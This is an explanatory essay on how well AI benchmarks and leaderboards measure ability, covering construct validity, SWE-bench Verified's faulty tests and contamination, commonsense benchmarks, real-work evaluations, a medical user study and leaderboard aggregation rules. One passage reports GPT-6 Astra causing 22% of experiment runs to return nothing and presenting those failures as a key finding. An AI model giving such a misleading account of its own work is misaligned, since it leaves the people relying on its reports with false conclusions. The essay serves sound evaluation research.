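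*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examines how benchmark papers get from a set of questions to a claim about an ability. The team started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language technology. A keyword search left 2,189, a language model cut these to 522, and human reviewers kept 445. The team divided these among 29 experts, who answered 21 questions about each paper.

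A benchmark uses a metric to score performance on a task that is meant to test an ability. In GSM8K, the school mathematics test, the ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer word problems, and the metric is exact match. If the task is a poor test of the ability, or the metric is a poor measure of performance on the task, conclusions about the ability can be wrong.

| What the experts found | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
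|---|---|
| A definition of the ability | 78.2% |
| Complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Items taken only from data that was easy to get | 12.3% |
| Items taken partly from such data | another 27.0% |
| A comparison with human results | 32.4% |
| An uncertainty estimate or a statistical test | 16.0% |
| Some evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

Nearly half of the definitions (47.8%) described contested concepts, such as "harmlessness". Only about 41% of the benchmarks therefore had a definition that most researchers would accept.

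Convenience sampling, or using whatever data is at hand, can distort a test in ways that are easy to miss. The AIME, an American mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. Bean and colleagues point out that a model's score on AIME questions wouldn't predict how well it handles larger numbers.

These percentages describe what researchers wrote in their papers, which is not quite the same as how good their benchmarks are. A benchmark can have excellent questions even if its paper never defines the ability being tested. The experts' judgements were also fairly noisy. When two of them read the same paper, their agreement beyond chance was 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The review covers papers up to 2024 and excludes benchmarks that companies released outside conferences, including some of the ones developers quote most often.

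Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Benchmark authors should define the ability, avoid measuring anything else, and choose items that represent the whole task. They should state the limits of reused data, check whether models have already seen the questions, and use statistics to compare models. They should also study the errors models make and argue explicitly that the test is valid.

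They apply the advice to GSM8K. Its problems require reading and arithmetic as well as reasoning, so a model can fail even when its reasoning is sound. They suggest letting the model answer with an expression, such as 12 × 7 + 5, and having software calculate the result, so that arithmetic mistakes don't count. They consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics problems, and ask for more care only when people treat it as a test of logical reasoning. This fairly modest request is close to what Raji and colleagues wanted.

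### The rise and fall of SWE-bench Verified

A benchmark can also lose validity over time. The original SWE-bench, from 2023, gives a model a real bug report from an open-source project and the code from before the fix. Hidden tests then check that the bug is gone and that nothing else has broken. Many of the problems turned out to be unfair, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three engineers on each problem. In August 2024 it published 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified, and developers came to routinely report scores on it when announcing new models.

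OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains why. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures. At least six engineers examined each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems.

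In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct fixes. One problem's tests require a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the bug report never mentions, so a model that fixes the bug but gives the function another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide. One bug report describes a single bug in a mathematical function, but the original programmer had fixed three bugs at once, and the tests check all three. A further 5.1% of the problems had miscellaneous defects.

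The 59.4% applies only to the 138 audited problems, which were the hardest for a strong model. It comes to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If none of the 82 could be solved fairly, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%, so the record of 80.9% was already close to the maximum. The slowdown in scores was therefore not good evidence that AI programming was levelling off.

Faulty tests lower scores, but scores rise when a benchmark's questions or answers have got into a model's training data, which is called contamination. SWE-bench is especially prone to it because its problems and their fixes are public, and developers train models on public code. OpenAI first noticed the contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI's audit had classed as almost impossible. One problem's tests require a parameter, `edit_only`, that the bug report doesn't specify. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning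 that this parameter may have been added around version 4.1 of the software, which it could have learned from the release notes. Solving 31 problems adds 6.2 percentage points to a score, about as much as the whole rise from 74.9% to 80.9%.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 prompt three models about every problem, over up to 15 turns, to test what they had memorized. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced details of some problems or repairs word for word. Because GPT-5 had been given the correct repairs and might have revealed them, another model checked the strongest cases for leaks. The experiment is good evidence that all three models had been trained on some of the material, but it doesn't show how many points each gained as a result, so nobody can correct the scores by subtracting a fixed amount.

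Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI switched to SWE-bench Pro. The same method found fewer and milder cases of contamination there, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. OpenAI also recommends tests that experts write privately, although these cost more.

Evaluators can also check for contamination by giving models a newer version of the same test. Bean and colleagues mention that models' scores dropped on new questions written in the style of GSM8K. A similar check on a video game had a better result. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GPT-6 Astra won 17% of its games at the hardest level of Slay the Spire, a strategy game that people have written about online for nearly a decade. It won 35% at the hardest level of the sequel, released in 2026. The sequel's hardest level is easier, so the two figures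 aren't directly comparable, but a model that relied only on text about the first game would probably have done much worse on the sequel.

### Does a commonsense score predict common sense?

A benchmark with sound questions and no contamination could still fail to predict anything useful. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, tested this for common sense, the everyday knowledge that people rarely state. They ran 23 open models on four popular commonsense benchmarks, which cover what an ambiguous word refers to (WinoGrande), how an everyday situation continues (HellaSwag), how people feel and react (Social IQA), and how to use objects (Physical IQA). Other researchers had found flaws in all four and published repaired versions with the bad questions removed or the wording changed, so Gevers and Daelemans ran those too.

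They compared the results with scores on eight smaller tasks that require the same kind of knowledge, such as recognising sarcasm or tracking a character's false beliefs. They also used three control tests, of grammar, science and mathematics, to help separate common sense from general ability.

In the most practical part of the study, they fitted a formula to five of the six model families and used it to predict the sixth family's scores. They measured the predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than giving every model the average score, and negative for anything worse. The table gives the best R² for formulas that include commonsense scores, first for accuracy and then for macro-F1, which weights rare and common answers equally.

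| Task | Items | Prediction for an unseen family |
|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | 192 | Good (0.48 and 0.27) |
| TRIP: are the events in a story physically possible? | 100 | Good (0.45 and 0.40) |
| Presupposition: what does a sentence take for granted? | 201 | Weak (0.24 and 0.08) |
| Implicature: what does a speaker imply? | 121 | Positive for macro-F1 only |
| Indirect requests | 64 | Positive for macro-F1 only |
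| TimeDial: times and durations in a conversation | 60 | Positive for accuracy, the only metric that applied |
| Types of sarcasm | 100 | None |
| Emotions behind a remark | 31 | None |

The benchmarks clearly helped predict results on the false-belief task. Adding the commonsense scores to model size and the control tests raised R² from −0.28 to 0.48. Gevers and Daelemans suspect that the benchmarks predicted results on this task and TRIP well because both tasks resemble the benchmarks, in that the model has to pick the option that fits a described situation.

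However, the benchmarks would have been little help in choosing a model. A model's rank among the 23 differed by an average of six places between a benchmark and a task, compared with 7.7 for two unrelated rankings. The top three on a benchmark and the top three on a task typically had about one model in common.

Repairing the benchmarks did not improve their predictions. Three of the four repaired versions ranked the models much as the originals had, probably because the bad questions had affected all the models in similar ways. The fourth, WinoWhat, is a reworded WinoGrande, and it did change the ranking but predicted less well. Its rank correlation with the false-belief task was 0.35, compared with 0.88 for WinoGrande. Repairing a benchmark is still worthwhile if it removes wrong answers, but it doesn't necessarily make the score more useful.

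The study also bears on construct validity. If Social IQA measured a distinct social ability, it should have predicted the social tasks better than the others, and likewise for the physical benchmarks. Overall, benchmarks correlated less with the tasks they matched than with those they didn't. When the researchers controlled for model size, model family and the control tests together, no correlation remained statistically significant, but with only 23 models they could easily have missed a real one.

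Some of the weak results may be due to the small tasks. Random error in either test lowers the correlation between them:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁ × R₂)

Here R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two tests, meaning the share of the variation in each test's scores that comes from real differences between the models. The benchmarks have at least 1,000 questions each, so their reliability is close to 1. For a model that gets half of 31 items right, the standard error is 9 points. If the models' true abilities on that task have a standard deviation of 10 points, the reliability is 10²/(10² + 9²), or 0.55, and a perfect relation would produce a correlation of only 0.74. With 192 items, the correlation would be 0.94. But noise can't be the whole explanation, because the presupposition task has the most items and the benchmarks predicted it poorly.

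The models, which include the Pythia and OPT families, are also old as of late 2026. Gevers and Daelemans scored every model by log-likelihood, so none could reason before answering, and the results may not hold for current chatbots. The eight tasks are themselves short multiple-choice tests, so even a strong correlation would have shown only that scores on one test predict scores on another.

### Tests made of real work

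Employers want to know how well a model does the job. Hundreds of experts worked to make the tasks in OpenAI's GDPval realistic, but Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* argues that GDPval is a poor early indicator of automation, because models beat the human results soon after its release. Hong and colleagues also note that AI's economic effects seem to be growing more slowly than its benchmark scores.

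This is why they turned to their own workplace. Mantell and Stewart write that the October round of their study had 11 tasks from five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and the design of experiments. Each model got its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee, and one attempt at each task without help.

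The study found mistakes that grading against an answer key would miss. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. Claude Fable 5.1 produced a graph too crowded to read easily, despite having many examples of Epoch's house style.

Scores on Epoch's index of benchmarks only partly matched results on its work tasks. By late October, GPT-6 Astra scored 169 on the index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 166, both a little higher than in Lee's earlier comparison, and each model met 65% of the requirements on the work tasks. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174, with GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied. But Hong found that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on the work tasks, 17 points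 below Claude Fable 5.2. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's model improved by about 17 points on these tasks between October and November and OpenAI's did not improve, although both had risen on the index.

The gap is uncertain because there are so few tasks. If a model's scores on 11 tasks have a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of its average is about 6 points, and a gap of 17 points is about two standard errors of the difference. That is probably more than luck, but the true gap could be much smaller or larger.

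The top-ranked model also changes with the selection of work. The industry newsletter SemiAnalysis built GDPx from 206 tasks in 11 fields where it expects the strongest models to matter most, including chip design, law and finance. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, although they found it bad at software engineering. Both tests consist of realistic work, but just as ImageNet did not measure vision in general, neither test measures work in general.

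Claude Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable basic chart on the first try, so Epoch's researchers partly automated that task and removed it from the study. The automation may be the study's best evidence of usefulness, but removing tasks that a model can already do lowers the average score.

The Remote Labor Index takes a similar approach on a larger scale, using 240 freelance projects from 23 fields that clients had paid professionals to do. Graders compare the agent's work with the professional's, and the agent succeeds only if its work is at least as good. When researchers introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. The standard error is about 3 points, so the improvement is far too large to be chance.

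When the index came out in October 2025, models were already doing very well on hard exams, but agents could finish only 2.5% of its freelance projects. Exam scores were therefore a very poor guide to whether agents could take over such work. The 2.5% figure accurately measured what agents could finish at the time, but it was a poor basis for predicting that these projects would stay out of reach for many years.

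The index also counts a project that is 90% finished as a failure, although that work might save a freelancer days. The 41.3% therefore measures how often an agent could replace the professional on a complete project, not how much faster a professional would work with the agent's help. The same issue arises with code that passes its tests but that a maintainer would send back.

### When a person uses the model

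In most conversations with a chatbot, the user decides what to tell it and what to do with the answer. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) is a randomised University of Oxford study of how much this matters for medical advice. Andrew Bean, who led the study, also led the review of 445 benchmarks.

The study had 1,298 participants in Britain and ten medical scenarios written by doctors. Participants read about a person's symptoms, named the conditions that might explain them, and chose what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use any source, such as a search engine. They also gave the scenarios directly to the three models.

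| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either measure. This comparison matters more than the one with the models alone for anyone deciding whether to offer patients a chatbot, because patients who don't get one will look for advice elsewhere. The comparison is fair because participants were assigned at random. If they had picked their own source, those who chose a chatbot might have already known more or less about medicine than the others.

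Users left out important symptoms when talking to the models, and when a model did mention the right condition, they often failed to include it in their own answers. Scores on medical exam questions didn't predict these failures. Neither did simulations in which another language model plays the patient, which many evaluators use as a cheaper substitute for human users.

The participants were not ill, and someone with real chest pain may describe it more carefully than someone reading about it. The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details, but only a new study with real users could measure that. Still, an exam gives the model all the relevant facts, so a higher exam score is no evidence that a model can get those facts from a user.

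The models' own results also illustrate the problem of construct validity. The models named a relevant condition 95% of the time but chose the right course of action only 56% of the time. "Medical ability" covers both skills, but a benchmark of diagnostic questions would have measured only the first.

### Large gaps and small gaps

Benchmark scores do broadly track progress. Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, and models with much higher scores usually do better work. For example, Epoch's index of cheaper benchmarks put three models in the same order as the Remote Labor Index, a more expensive test that uses freelance projects. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra tied on Epoch's index in October at 169 points, and in Anthropic's comparison each completed about 21% of the freelance projects. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 points and completed about twice as many.

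This is compatible with the 17-point surprise at Epoch, because a score can be a good guide to large differences and a poor guide to small ones. Suppose that the quality of a model's work in some use equals its benchmark score plus a deviation peculiar to that use, and that these deviations are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 points. If two models' scores differ by g points, the chance that the higher-scoring model does the better work is

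Φ( g / (5√2) )

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below z.

| Gap in benchmark score | Chance that the higher-scoring model does better work |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 56% |
| 2 points | 61% |
| 5 points | 76% |
| 10 points | 92% |
| 20 points | 99.8% |

A comparison of this year's models with those from two years ago usually belongs near the bottom of this table, and a buyer's comparison of the two current leaders belongs near the top. The same benchmark can therefore be informative for the first comparison and useless for the second.

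The defence doesn't cover every use. Gevers and Daelemans tested models ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, so there were large differences to detect, but the benchmarks still failed to predict performance on several tasks. For those tasks, the deviations must be large compared with the differences in score.

The deviations can also grow over time. Hong and colleagues compare some models to students coached for one particular exam, and Bean and colleagues warn that a field that keeps selecting methods by the same benchmark will gradually overfit to it, even if no questions leak. SWE-bench Verified was a strong signal of progress in 2024 but a weak one by early 2026. A buyer who relies on a benchmark because it once predicted good work should therefore check that it still does for newer models.

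## What does a leaderboard's single number hide?

Many people check a model's place on a leaderboard without ever looking at individual benchmarks. Models rarely rank in the same order on every test, so a leaderboard needs an aggregation rule for turning the separate results into one score or ranking. Most public leaderboards use the average score, the share of comparisons that a model wins, or a statistical model fitted to users' votes.

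### A coder and a translator

The arithmetic mean is the simplest rule. If a model scores s₁ to sₙ on n tasks,

mean = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

Suppose two models take one coding test and one translation test.

| Model | Coding | Translation | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 80 | 60 | 70.0 |
| Q | 70 | 75 | 72.5 |

Q leads because the plain mean gives each test half the weight. If coding has weight w and translation has weight 1 − w, P scores 60 + 20w and Q scores 75 − 5w, so P is ahead whenever w is above 0.6. The same test scores can therefore support different rankings for different users. Someone who spends 90% of her time on code should rank P first, by 78.0 to 70.5, while someone who spends 90% of his time on translation should rank Q first, by 74.5 to 62.0.

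A plain mean also involves a choice of weights. If a suite has three coding tests and one translation test, coding gets 75% of the weight, and P leads if it does equally well on all three coding tests. Benchmark builders have written far more tests of programming than of most other work, so an average over existing tests will favor programming even if nobody intended it.

The spread of scores on each test also affects a ranking by average score. If models range from 20 to 80 on one test and from 88 to 92 on another, the first test almost entirely determines the order. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, add that a point is easier to gain on some tasks than on others, so developers can raise their average most easily by working on those tasks.

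A mean also leaves out anything that nobody scored. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 objection by Kawin Ethayarajh and Dan Jurafsky that leaderboards measure how good a model's predictions are but ignore practical burdens such as the model's size. A company that runs a model on its own computers might prefer one that is a point less accurate but needs a tenth of the memory.

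### The rise and end of the Open LLM Leaderboard

Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which ran on lm-eval, always ranked models by an average score. It opened in 2023 with four tests and soon had six, including MMLU, WinoGrande and GSM8K. At first it averaged the raw scores, even though a model that guesses gets about 50% on WinoGrande, which has two options per question, 25% on MMLU, and almost 0% on GSM8K, where it has to write a number.

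The second version, from June 2024, corrected for this by rescaling each score before averaging:

rescaled score = 100 × (score − chance) / (100 − chance)

Suppose model R scores 70% on a two-option test and 40% on a written mathematics test, while model S scores 60% and 52%. S has the higher plain mean, 56 against 55. If the scores are rescaled so that guessing earns 0 and a perfect score stays at 100, the two-option scores become 40 and 20, and R leads by 40 to 36. The correction is sensible, since 60% on a two-option test is only 10 points better than guessing, but it also doubles the weight of each point on that test.

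Hugging Face replaced the tests at the same time because the old ones had become too easy and some models' scores suggested contamination. The leaderboard also attracted many entries that were slight variations on each other. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, found complete results for 4,507 models on one of the new tests, BIG-Bench Hard, from only 718 accounts.

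A developer can raise a model's rank on such a leaderboard without seeing the test questions, by training the model on similar questions in the same format. In an essay published by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt suggests giving every model the same task-specific training before the test, so that all are equally prepared. This is practical for a dozen models, but a leaderboard with thousands of entries would need thousands of extra training runs.

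The fixed format also hurt models that nobody had tuned to it. On the second version's mathematics test, the scoring software missed many correct answers because the models wrote them in an unexpected format. When Hugging Face marked the answers again with better software in February 2025, scores rose by almost 5 points on average. The company closed the leaderboard the following month because the tests had fallen behind what newer models could do and it didn't want people to keep optimising for them.

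Current indices combine more kinds of work. The version of the Intelligence Index that the testing company Artificial Analysis introduced in January 2026 used ten tests in four equally weighted groups: work as an agent, coding, general abilities and scientific reasoning. None of the ten tested translation, so the translator's main concern had no weight. Epoch AI's index estimates a difficulty for each benchmark and an ability for each model from whatever scores are available, instead of averaging them, so the models needn't all have taken the same tests. But a user still can't tell from the result which model is better at translation.

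### How two newcomers can swap the leaders

Averaging makes little sense when tasks have different metrics, such as accuracy on one and a translation score on another. Stanford's HELM originally got around this with the mean win rate, which uses only the order of the models on each task. With m models and n tasks,

mean win rate of a model = (1/n) × Σ (number of other models it beats on the task) / (m − 1)

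Suppose model A beats model B on the first two of three tasks, but loses to it on the third. Models C and D then join the leaderboard. They score below both A and B on the first two tasks, but below B and above A on the third.

| Models compared | Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| | B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| A, B, C and D | A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
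| | B | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.78 |

B has overtaken A, although neither model changed and A still beats B on two of the three tasks. The new order is defensible because C and D both fall between B and A on the third task, which suggests that B's lead there is large, while A's leads on the other two may be narrow. But the order depends on which other models are included. If C and D had done worse than A on the third task as well, A would have stayed ahead.

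Real rankings have the same weakness. Zhang and Hardt took eleven leaderboards that use this rule, including three from HELM, and ranked only the top fifth of the models on each. They then searched for weaker models whose addition would change that order most. In this worst case, some top model moved by at least half the length of the list on more than half of the leaderboards.

### Arrow's theorem

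In 1950, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting system based on rankings can have a handful of properties that most people would want. Zhang and Hardt apply his theorem to benchmarks by treating tasks as voters and models as candidates. If there are at least three models and three tasks, no rule that works only from the tasks' rankings can produce an overall ranking and also meet all of these conditions:

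- It works for every possible combination of rankings.
- If every task ranks A above B, so does the leaderboard.
- The order of A and B on the leaderboard depends only on how the tasks order A and B, not on any other model.
- No single task dictates the result regardless of the others.

Mean win rate breaks the third condition, as we saw with C and D. Pairwise majority, which puts A above B if A wins on most tasks, meets that condition but may not produce a ranking. *Beyond Arrow*, by Gordienko and colleagues, gives an example from HELM's results on the formal logic questions in MMLU, using three metrics in place of tasks.

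| Metric | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 (0.65) | Qwen1.5 (0.49) | GPT-3.5 (0.40) |
| Time in seconds | Qwen1.5 (0.32) | GPT-3.5 (0.41) | GPT-4 (0.49) |
| Output length in bytes | GPT-3.5 (1.00) | GPT-4 (1.17) | Qwen1.5 (2.00) |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of three metrics, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two. Any leaderboard that orders these models will therefore rank at least one above a model that beats it on most of the metrics. Researchers who looked for such cycles among accuracy and efficiency metrics found at least one in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects.

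The theorem does not apply to the arithmetic mean, because the mean uses the size of the gaps between scores as well as their order. Under a mean, adding C and D can never change the order of A and B. But the mean assumes that a point on one task is worth as much as a point on another, which is what the coder and the translator disagree about.

Another way out is to relax the first condition, which requires a rule that works for every possible combination of rankings. Real metrics don't produce every combination. Suppose the models can be arranged in a line, for example from most accurate to fastest, so that each metric ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it on either side. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. If the number of metrics is odd, comparing each pair of models by majority vote then always gives a consistent ranking and meets the other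 three conditions.

Gordienko and colleagues checked how often HELM's MMLU results have this structure or one of two similar ones. Across combinations of 83 sets of models and 42 sets of metrics, at least one of the structures held on all 57 subjects 46.5% of the time. These structures guarantee that majority voting gives a consistent order, but voting can also give one without them. It did so in 93.7% of all individual cases, with or without the structures, compared with 66.6% for random rankings. Part of this success is trivial, because four of the six metrics were versions of accuracy that differed only in how strictly they matched the answer. With just one accuracy metric, time and length, the share of consistent orders fell to 80.8%. Larger sets of models also had the required structure less often, which is a concern for leaderboards with hundreds of entries.

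They advise testing for a consistent ranking and publishing it only if one exists. Otherwise, one model may still beat every other. If none does, the leaderboard can publish a shortlist, the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. Of 80 datasets from OpenML, a platform for sharing machine-learning experiments, 40 gave a full ranking and another 21 had an outright winner. For 18 of the remaining 19, the shortlist was smaller than the full set of models.

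### Variety costs stability

A suite that covers many kinds of task should be fairer to people with different needs. However, the more the tasks' rankings differ, the more the overall ranking depends on how someone weights the tasks. Zhang and Hardt measured both sides of this trade-off. Their measure of diversity is 0 if all tasks rank the models identically and 1 if the rankings look random.

To measure how stable a ranking by mean score is, they imagined replacing some of the correct answers in a task with random ones. This shrinks the differences between models on that task but shouldn't change their order, so it ought not to affect the overall ranking. But in a mean, it has the same effect as giving the task less weight. They then searched for the combination of noise levels across tasks that changed the overall ranking most.

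| Benchmark | Diversity | Pairs of models whose order reversed |
|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard, first version | 0.82 | 54% |

The correlation between diversity and this kind of instability was 0.96 across the benchmarks that rank by a mean and 0.61 across those that rank by win rate, where the disturbance was adding weaker models.

The 54% figure exaggerates the problem. The search could remove nearly all of a task's correct answers, which amounts to removing the task. The experiment also covered only the top 100 of several thousand models, and top models tend to have similar scores. A milder version is more informative for ordinary use. It required every task to keep at least half of its correct answers, so that no task counted more than twice as much as another. Even then, 13% of the pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard changed places,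 and one model could move by about 45 places. Few people could say with confidence that reasoning should count the same as mathematics rather than twice as much, so a gap of that size in the ranking meant very little.

### How much of a suite must a cheat train on?

The rule also affects how easily a developer can reach first place by training on the test questions. Under a mean, large gains on a few tasks are enough. Suppose a suite has 20 tasks, the leader averages 80 and a rival averages 70, so the rival trails by 200 points in total. If the rival scores 45 on each of four tasks, memorising the answers to those four raises each score to 100, which adds 220 points and puts it in first place.

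Mean win rate limits how much a model can gain from any one task. Once a model is best at a task, a higher score there doesn't raise its win rate, so it has to overtake its rivals on many tasks. In their paper on rigging, Gordienko and colleagues calculated, for each model on two suites, the smallest number of tasks its developer would have to train on to put it first. The table gives the result for the median model.

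| Rule | MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

The calculation assumes that training a model on a task's questions gives it a perfect score on that task and does not change its other scores. Real cheating is less efficient, so these numbers are rough lower bounds. They also describe a typical model, but developers already near the top have the strongest motive to cheat and need fewer tasks to reach first place. On MMLU, 14% of the models could have taken first place by training on at most five subjects when models were ranked by mean score. When they were ranked by mean win rate, the share was 5%, or one model out of 22.

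The paper also proves that, under mean win rate, finding the set of tasks that takes the least effort to cheat on is computationally intractable in general. This offers little protection in practice, since the researchers found the best strategies for both suites with standard software.

HELM nevertheless switched from mean win rate to mean score in 2025 for its new Capabilities leaderboard. Its developers disliked that a model's win rate depends on which other models are listed and can change with tiny differences in score. Those are good reasons, but the mean score is somewhat less resistant to cheating.

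### When voters want different things

LMArena replaces exam questions with votes. A user types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. To turn these votes into a ranking, LMArena fits a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model i a single quality score θᵢ and assumes that

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

Software finds the scores that make the actual votes most probable. If A wins 730 of 1,000 votes against B, the best estimate of the gap between them is ln(730/270), or about 1.0. If B leads C by the same amount, the formula implies that A would win about 88% of votes against C, even if nobody has compared the two. LMArena shows some pairs more often than others because votes on those pairs reduce uncertainty faster, so it weights each vote to correct for this.

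The formula does not account for who is voting. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) explains why this matters with an example of six models, a to f. In one population, 60% of users rank the models from a to f, and the other 40% rank them in the reverse order. The second population has ten equal groups, each with a different ranking. Every user in it ranks a, b or c first and f fourth.

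In both populations, a wins 60% of votes against b, b wins 60% against c, and so on for every pair. The votes are identical, so both populations produce the same Bradley–Terry ranking of a, b, c, d, e, f. If users try the top three models and keep the one they like best, everyone in the second population finds their favourite, but 40% of users in the first see only the three models they like least.

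Haghtalab and colleagues propose a condition that would rule this out. For every k, at most 1/k of users should prefer any given model outside the top k to all k models in it. Here, 40% of users prefer f to all of the top three, which is more than a third. Moving f up to second place would fix the problem, but detecting it requires votes from the same user on several pairs, because the two populations look alike when each user votes only once.

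To test whether this happens in practice, they simulated users based on LMArena's data, with 20 leading models and one cluster of users for each of the 20 largest categories of request. The Bradley–Terry ranking violated the condition for the top four and top five when users in a cluster had very similar tastes, and for only the top five when tastes varied moderately. It never violated the condition when tastes varied a lot, because no large group shared similar tastes. Their own methods always met the condition. The failures were few, and the simulation assumes that people who make the same kind of request want the same models. If so, separate rankings for coding and translation would help, but they would do less for groups that cut across subjects, such as people who like short answers and people who like thorough ones.

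Votes can also be manipulated. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) cites evidence that companies distorted comparisons on Chatbot Arena, the former name of LMArena's leaderboard, by reporting results selectively. For example, if a developer tests ten equally good versions of a model, each with a standard error of 10 points, and publishes only the best result, that result will be about 15 points too high on average.

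### The case for one number

All these rules would agree if every task ranked the models the same way. The best argument for a single number is that benchmarks come close to doing so in practice.

In the cybersecurity audit by Berriche and colleagues, for example, one common factor accounted for 95% of the variation. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, found something similar on a much wider range of tests. They collected 2,604 published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, but more than three quarters of the model-benchmark pairs had no score. Where the data were complete, two factors explained over 90% of the variation. The first is general capability, and scores on all 133 benchmarks rise with it. The second separates coding and work with long documents from web research and competition mathematics.

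They used this pattern to predict missing scores. After a transformation that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%,

predicted score = benchmark's average + model's overall advantage + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂

where the two u's describe the model and the two v's describe the benchmark. When they hid half of a model's known scores, the median error of the predictions was 4.6 points. With just five benchmarks as input (GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1), it was 3.9 points. That figure is flattering, because they chose the five on the same data and counted the five known scores as errors of zero. A harder trial used 27 models and, for each, only data from before its release. Five randomly chosen scores were then enough to predict the rest with a median error of 4.8 points, again with the known scores counted as zero.

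A developer who tests a new version every week can run a few cheap tests each time and save the expensive ones for the final version.

Hardt offers a different defence in his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Absolute scores don't carry over even between similar datasets, but rankings often do, so a benchmark can still identify the better method. Models that did better on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures of things like frogs and trucks, generally also did better on the much larger ImageNet, and ImageNet's ranking held on many other collections. Researchers also built a dataset called ImageNot from noisy web data, making it as unlike ImageNet as possible at the same size. When they trained the main models of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the ranking was the same.

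However, Hardt doesn't apply this defence to today's leaderboards, for two reasons. The ImageNet models were all trained on the same data, whereas nobody outside a company knows what data its language model was trained on. ImageNet was also a single task, while current leaderboards combine many and so face Arrow's problem. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), an interview about his book on benchmarking, says he believes benchmarks are "fundamentally broken" but fixable.

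### What the common factor leaves out

A coder and a translator may still prefer different models even when a common factor explains 95% of the variation, because that percentage depends on which models are in the sample. Zeng and Papailiopoulos included models from 1 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters, and large models beat tiny ones at nearly everything. Kearns analysed Open LLM Leaderboard results and concluded that the dominant factor there appears to be a proxy for model size.

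Suppose that a score is the sum of general ability and a strength or weakness peculiar to the task. Across all models, general ability has a standard deviation of 20 points and the peculiar part has one of 4.6. The common factor's share of the variation is then

20² / (20² + 4.6²) = 95%

Now take only the leading models, whose general ability varies with a standard deviation of 3 points. If their peculiar strengths vary as much as before, the share is

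3² / (3² + 4.6²) = 30%

The tests are the same, but most of the difference between these models now lies in what the common factor leaves out.

The prediction results are consistent with this. Zeng and Papailiopoulos report that their method correctly ordered 84% of all model pairs on a benchmark, and 92% of pairs whose true scores differed by at least 5 points. Both figures are medians over benchmarks, so they give only a rough estimate of the accuracy for pairs less than 5 points apart, which is about 56%, compared with 50% for guessing.

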